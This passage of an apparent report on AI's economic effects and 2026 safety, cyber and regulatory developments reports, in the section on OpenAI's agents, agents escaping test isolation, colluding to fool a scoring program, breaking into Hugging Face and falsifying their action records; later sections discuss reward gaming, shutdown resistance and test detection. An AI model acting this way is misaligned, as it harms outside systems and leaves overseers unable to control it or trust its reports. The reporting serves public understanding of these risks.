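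The 20% is also too high because it uses the 175% increase in output per minute, while the formula requires the share of labor costs saved, which can't exceed 100%. The two measures are close only for small improvements. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per minute saves 64% of the labor cost, which reduces the gain to about 7%.

### When the slowest tasks limit growth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at part of the economy's work. Their answer depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, applied here to tasks rather than to labor and compute. If σ is below 1, the scarcest tasks limit output. When work that accounts for a share s of GDP becomes unlimited, output rises by a factor of

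(1 / (1 − s))<sup>σ/(1 − σ)</sup>

| Work that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| All work done by thinking (a third of GDP) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of GDP | 3.6 | 20 | 100 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, AI that did half of all the work people now do, instantly and without limit, would raise GDP by less than 20%. The formula understates the gain because it assumes displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks, they would ease some of the scarcity there.

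In the full version of their model, machines also help produce new ideas. These ideas improve the machines, which makes more tasks worth automating, so growth accelerates. The pace depends on how fast machines improve compared with people. In the US private business sector since 1950, machines have improved faster than people by at least 3.6 percentage points a year. If AI continues that pattern, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In the computer industry, the gap was 9.5 points. If the whole economy behaved like that industry, growth would pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Income would then become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always needed a person.

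The weakest part of this work is its measurement of past automation. Nobody recorded which tasks companies automated each year, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research estimate the rate. If the true rate was half the estimate, the minimum gap in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

Growth statistics won't soon show whether some tasks will always need people. In the slower version of the model, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether all tasks are eventually automated or people keep 3% of them forever.

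### When machines can do almost everything

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation in which investment pays for compute, compute automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. At that rate, the world economy would double in less than four years.

The slowest tasks limit output in GATE too, but less than in Jones and Tonetti's model, because GATE's default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.61. In the table above, that difference in σ alone raises the gain from automating all thinking work from 19% to almost 90%. GATE's other crucial assumption is that enough compute can automate any task, including physical work, without extra equipment such as robots. Under this assumption, companies can add AI workers as fast as they can add chips and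 improve software. No economy has ever been able to add human workers that fast.

The default settings predict 23% growth in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The same settings imply that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that actual investment is too low. But investors may doubt that every task can be automated, or that they would keep the profits.

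Potlogea and Ho tried to make the GATE model's forecasts less extreme by adding uncertain investors, developers who capture only part of the benefit, and displaced workers who never find other work. Simulated growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated. The technical paper, *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (2025), lists omissions that could raise or lower the result. A shortage of training data could slow automation, while AI's help with research in other fields could speed up growth.

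In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh find that the effect of automation on wages depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do all the work people do. If there is a maximum, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation. If there is no maximum and enough very hard tasks remain, wages rise forever. Even then, wages can fall for a time if automation moves too quickly, according to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

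Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios assume full automation in 5 and 20 years. Those dates come from a guess Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023.

Explosive growth may not require nearly full automation. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is impossible, so the simulation can show a sharp acceleration but not where it would end. The acceleration requires the feedback from better technology and higher output to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and it is still uncertain whether this holds for AI research.

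### Use and profits in 2026

Between November 2025 and January 2026, the US Census Bureau added questions about AI to its regular business survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used AI.

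Firms expected total AI use to reach 22% within six months. By December 2026 the Census figure was about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, so adoption is rising roughly as fast as businesses expected. Adoption is quick by historical standards but much slower than the growth of AI's capabilities.

People have taken up AI faster than companies have, though many use it lightly. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* puts self-reported use of generative AI at 62% in May 2026, with only a quarter of users using it every day. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. Narayanan cites an earlier estimate that when about 40% of US adults used generative AI, it assisted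 with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Profits have responded even less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The other companies may still have gained from AI. If competitors all cut costs at once, they may have to pass the savings on to customers, so productivity can rise without a rise in profits.

National productivity figures may be starting to show an effect from AI. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas originally wrote that the gains researchers found in individual tasks were not visible in the wider economy. After a large upward revision to the data, he wrote in March 2026 that he now saw signs of them. A single revision is weak evidence, because productivity changes for many reasons besides AI.

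### Jobs

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, then compares workers of different ages.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10%. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. It comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and appears mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks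 instead of to help with them.

Older workers show no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew about 6% across their sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some differences between exposed and other jobs began before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed higher interest rates, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, which weakens that explanation.

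Other studies agree more about young people than about employment as a whole:

- The Banque de France, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount.
- SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young exposed workers in the United States and Britain.
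- Economists at the New York Fed found little evidence of a fall in job postings for exposed occupations, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026).
- The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US count 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

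The New York Fed's result can fit with the payroll data, because job postings may hold up while employers choose more experienced applicants. Some companies also advertise jobs they don't seriously intend to fill.

The Burning Glass figures are harder to reconcile with the growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found. The difference may be partly because the payroll sample includes only companies that stayed in the data from 2021 to 2026, and employment at such companies grew faster than in the country as a whole. The 1.5 million shortfall also depends on whether the pre-pandemic trend would have continued without AI. The report attributes the shortfall to people companies never hired and names AI only as a possible cause.

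It is fairly well established that entry-level hiring has weakened in jobs exposed to AI, and AI is plausibly part of the reason. The evidence that AI has reduced total employment is much weaker. Better agents could reduce it if they take over the work of experienced staff, whose knowledge is hard to write down and has protected them so far.

### Science and medicine

Biology already shows some of the potential benefits of better AI. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Finding a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years, whereas DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. But knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards developing a drug.

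Researchers at Insilico Medicine, a drug company, went further and used AI both to choose a target for treating a deadly lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a twelve-week trial of the drug in 71 patients. On average, patients on the highest dose could exhale 98 milliliters more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could exhale 20 milliliters less. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so only a larger and longer trial can show whether the drug works.

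Slow tasks such as clinical trials limit the gains from speeding up other work. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. An AI that discovered drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight. An AI that better predicted which drugs would work could be worth more, because roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Raising the success rate from 10% to 20% would halve the number of candidates companies have to test for each approved drug.

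An existing AI system already diagnoses simulated cases more accurately than doctors. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compares the company's system, MAI-DxO, with general physicians on cases where both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The study involved no real patients, so we don't yet know how much the system would improve patients' health.

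### Which effects need further progress

If models stopped improving today, many of their economic effects would still be to come. In the experiment with 500 professionals, people with AI produced 81% more per minute, equivalent to saving 45% of the labor cost. If companies used models that good for every exposed task, Acemoglu's formula would give a gain of about 5% (0.199 × 0.45 × 0.57). Ten more years of progress would raise that to only about 7%. By this estimate, most of the gain comes from models that already exist, and about three-quarters of US businesses have not started using them. Entry-level hiring could also keep falling as more businesses adopt AI.

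The arithmetic gives that answer because it holds the share of tasks exposed to AI at a fifth. Further progress would matter most by raising that share. This would require models reliable enough to work unsupervised for days and robots that can handle unfamiliar physical work. The forecasts of very fast growth all depend on advances of this kind or on AI taking over research. Level funding would therefore threaten those forecasts much more than it would threaten the gains from better use of current models.

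### The boom and a possible bust

Building data centers raises GDP immediately, whether or not the AI inside them turns out to be useful. The big cloud companies are expected to increase their capital spending by $361 billion in 2026, which is a little over 1% of the roughly $32 trillion US GDP. The effect of this increase on US growth is smaller than that, because the companies import much of the equipment, especially chips from Taiwan, and build some of the data centers abroad.

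Investment adds to economic growth only while it is rising. If companies spend the same amount two years in a row, construction continues, but the spending contributes nothing to growth in the second year. The plateau that JPMorgan forecasts for 2028 would therefore remove a boost to growth even without a bust.

A bust would do more damage. If AI investment reached the $1.4 trillion that JPMorgan expects for 2027 and then fell by three-quarters, the lost spending would equal about 0.9% of world output. The loss would be a much larger share of output in the economies that build the chips and data centers. Falling share prices would also hurt consumer demand. By a common rule of thumb, households spend about three cents less for each dollar of stock-market wealth they lose, so a $10 trillion fall in US shares would reduce spending by about $300 billion, or nearly 1% of US GDP.

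The 2001 recession that followed the dot-com crash was short and mild, partly because shareholders, rather than banks, took most of the losses. AI companies now borrow heavily, so lenders would bear more of the losses in an AI crash.

A recession might also speed up automation. Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that US companies eliminated routine jobs mostly during downturns and did not bring them back in the recoveries. If that pattern holds, a collapse in AI investment that caused a recession could slow the development of new models but still lead employers to replace more people with existing models.

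## Safety, security and the concentration of power if capabilities keep advancing

More capable models are more useful to criminals and more dangerous when they do something their developers did not intend. These dangers depend on the level of capability, so they would remain even if progress stopped. Rapid progress makes them harder to manage because testers, security teams and legislators have less time to deal with each model before the next arrives. Even a perfectly reliable model could do great harm if the few people who controlled it used it to gain power over everyone else.

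Level funding would give people more time to prepare, but criminals could still misuse existing models, and the same few companies might stay in control.

### Cyberattacks

Greater capability has most clearly led to harm in computer security. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers using software that security teams wrote to test their own employers' defenses. They run it on cheap open models or through illegally resold access. AI agents then search for weaknesses faster and more thoroughly than people do, and at little cost. Attackers reportedly used one of these tools in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

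The NCSC found that the weaknesses the attackers exploited were not new, and thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents are also easy to detect for now.

Better models did not obviously cause a rise in serious cyberattacks before September 2026. The UK's NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026 (ITPro, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*), down from 204 the year before (CPO Magazine, *UK NCSC Annual Report*). The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, so the fall may not be real.

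The newest models can do more than exploit old weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network with strong security, without deliberately leaving a way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time it tried to break in, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the test doesn't show that the models could evade a competent security team.

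Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested models on real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI released the model in September with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra*. If a developer released the weights of such a model, attackers could remove its protections, and the NCSC's advice about ordinary good practice might no longer be enough.

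### What OpenAI's agents did

Agents have also attacked outside systems without anyone asking them to. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed an incident.

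The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and had accidentally given some of them impossible tasks. It meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Most of this material was about how to trick the automated scoring program into passing the agents. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

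Together, the agents achieved things that none could have achieved alone. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own scores but help the other agents. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical, and joined in anyway. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. Where agents gave a reason for tampering, it was always to fool the scoring program, not people.

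The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them more than a thousand complete records. Their agreement with the company excluded earlier incidents during training, a later breach of OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, although the investigators say they noted any important removals.

The cause remains largely unexplained. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants outsiders to examine next, including whether particular training runs rewarded this behavior and whether the fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

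### The argument over catastrophic risk

Some researchers fear that much more capable AI could kill enormous numbers of people or permanently take control away from humanity. People might use AI to cause such a catastrophe deliberately. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

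Training could also lead to a catastrophe. Developers reward results they can measure, so a model may learn to score well in ways nobody wanted, as the agents in July tried to do. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power and no interruptions, so a capable enough system might resist being shut down whatever its goal. Tests may miss the problem because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic adds that if AI systems start building their own successors, rare faults in today's models could compound until people lose control.

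Skeptics think people would stop such a system long before then. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations give a system important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones, so they would usually notice a dangerous system early. The Hugging Face attack also slowed after many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at four leading companies. According to URIBurner's summary of the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorized operations but could not protect them well against an active effort to shut them down.

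These replies are reassuring about today's models but less so about future ones. OpenAI had not given the agents involved in July any important responsibility, and they still did harm by escaping from a test. METR's finding is about the models of early 2026, and at the latest pace, time horizons will have doubled at least twice since then.

The disagreement is mostly about whether people will get better at noticing and stopping bad behavior as fast as models become more capable. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. When the researchers answered, large groups of agents secretly working together against their instructions were still hypothetical.

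### Less time to test, repair and legislate

Finding a model's faults takes time, and hiring more testers only partly makes up for a shorter schedule. Suppose testers find a fifth of the remaining serious faults each month. Then 51% of the faults are left after three months and 7% after a year. To get down to 7% in three months, the testers would have to find 59% of the remaining faults each month.

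AI can help with this work. Anthropic calculated that if Claude had reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But finding flaws faster doesn't help much if people can't fix them. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, and patching them became the bottleneck. The Record reports that the NCSC has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates.

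Defenders with access to the best models get a head start, because attackers may have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or block misuse. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

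A few months can make a large difference. Suppose a company needs eight months to repair its systems. If open models are ten months behind, it finishes two months before they catch up. If they are four months behind, attackers have four months to exploit whatever it hasn't fixed. AISI's estimate rests on only two recent open models, and AISI does not know whether open models will match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April.

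Laws take much longer to produce than new models do. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a bill in March 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*. Illinois passed a similar law in 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

| From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act proposed, March 2025 | In force, January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois law signed, July 2026 | In force, January 2027 | 6 |
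| Illinois law signed, July 2026 | Audits become compulsory, January 2028 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-6, September 2026 | 5 |

When legislators proposed the RAISE Act, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 it had risen to as much as 27 hours, and the law was still not in force. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow 32-fold between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of compulsory audits.

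Legislators can reduce this problem by writing rules for any model above a certain size instead of for particular dangers. But they still face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to act. Early rules may turn out to be useless and hard to remove, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

### Who controls the most capable models

Few organizations can afford to compete at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power the five developers with the most were using in December 2025.

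| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

The leaders on the list are close together, so no single company dominated, but the group could shrink. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, which suggests that even a very rich company may find it more profitable to supply its rivals than to use all its capacity itself.

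Universities can't compete on this scale. Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities and research institutes, started in 2024 with about $400 million of public and private money, less than the estimated $500 million in compute for one leading training run. Academics can still do valuable work on smaller models, but they depend on companies for access to the best ones. Some safety research also requires a model's weights.

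Smaller states have a similar problem. Spending 1% of national output on AI compute would be a huge commitment, but it would buy a country with an annual output of $100 billion only two such training runs a year. Its budget would be a fiftieth of what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. Most countries will therefore use models that foreign companies control and can withdraw. Many also start with few AI users. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but Bengio and colleagues put the share at probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

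Concentrated control of AI is dangerous because it could weaken a check on power. A ruler who wants to spy on a whole population or crush a protest has always needed many officials and soldiers, some of whom might refuse. If AI could do their work, whoever controlled it would need far fewer willing people. Anthropic lists surveillance of whole populations and manipulation tailored to each person among the possible abuses. These could happen even if the company that built the models meant no harm, since a government could demand access to them or someone could steal them.

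Cheaper models work against this concentration. If better chips and methods together cut the cost of matching a given ability 4.2-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a level budget, a model that costs $500 million in compute today would cost about $120 million next year and less than $7 million in three years. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. On hacking tasks that both models always completed, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

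Control of the newest abilities can become more concentrated even as older abilities spread to almost everyone. How much power the leading developers gain depends on how much of an advantage a lead of several months gives them, which could be large if AI research becomes mostly automated. But open models also give more people access to dangerous abilities, so a policy that reduces the concentration of power may increase the risk of misuse, and vice versa.

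### Public opinion and the law

AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Warnings about extinction were prominent in the news that September, which may have raised these figures. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

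Governments and companies responded in 2026 mainly by asking for more information and better internal controls.

| Measure | Main requirements | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger; annual outside audits from 2028 | Yes, from January 2027 |
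| White House accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee | No |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared alerts about serious incidents | No |

The main duties in New York's RAISE Act apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer that had raised billions from investors but had very little revenue would be exempt from them. A new state office will evaluate the large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

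The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An amendment cut these from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. OpenAI plans to spend about $3 million on compute every half hour in 2026, so bad publicity will probably deter large developers more than the fines will.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) sets out the reporting deadlines. The law's outside audits go further than anything in New York's law, but the auditors check compliance, so the audits' value depends partly on how demanding each developer's own safety framework is.

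**The White House accord.** The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an AI accord with President Trump in September. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for their controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

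Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call in November. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

None of the four measures limits how much a company spends on AI or how much compute it uses. New York's figure of 10<sup>26</sup> operations only determines which models the law covers. The original RAISE Act came closest to a limit, since it would have prohibited companies from deploying models that posed a risk of critical harm. That rule applied to a model's use, not its training, and legislators replaced the text before it took effect. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* presents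 the new version mainly as a transparency measure.

The measures could still slow AI indirectly. An auditor might find a problem that delays a release, or alarming incident reports might persuade legislators to pass stricter laws. But a limit on compute would be hard to enforce across borders. Satellites can spot a large data center, but Anthropic warns that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.
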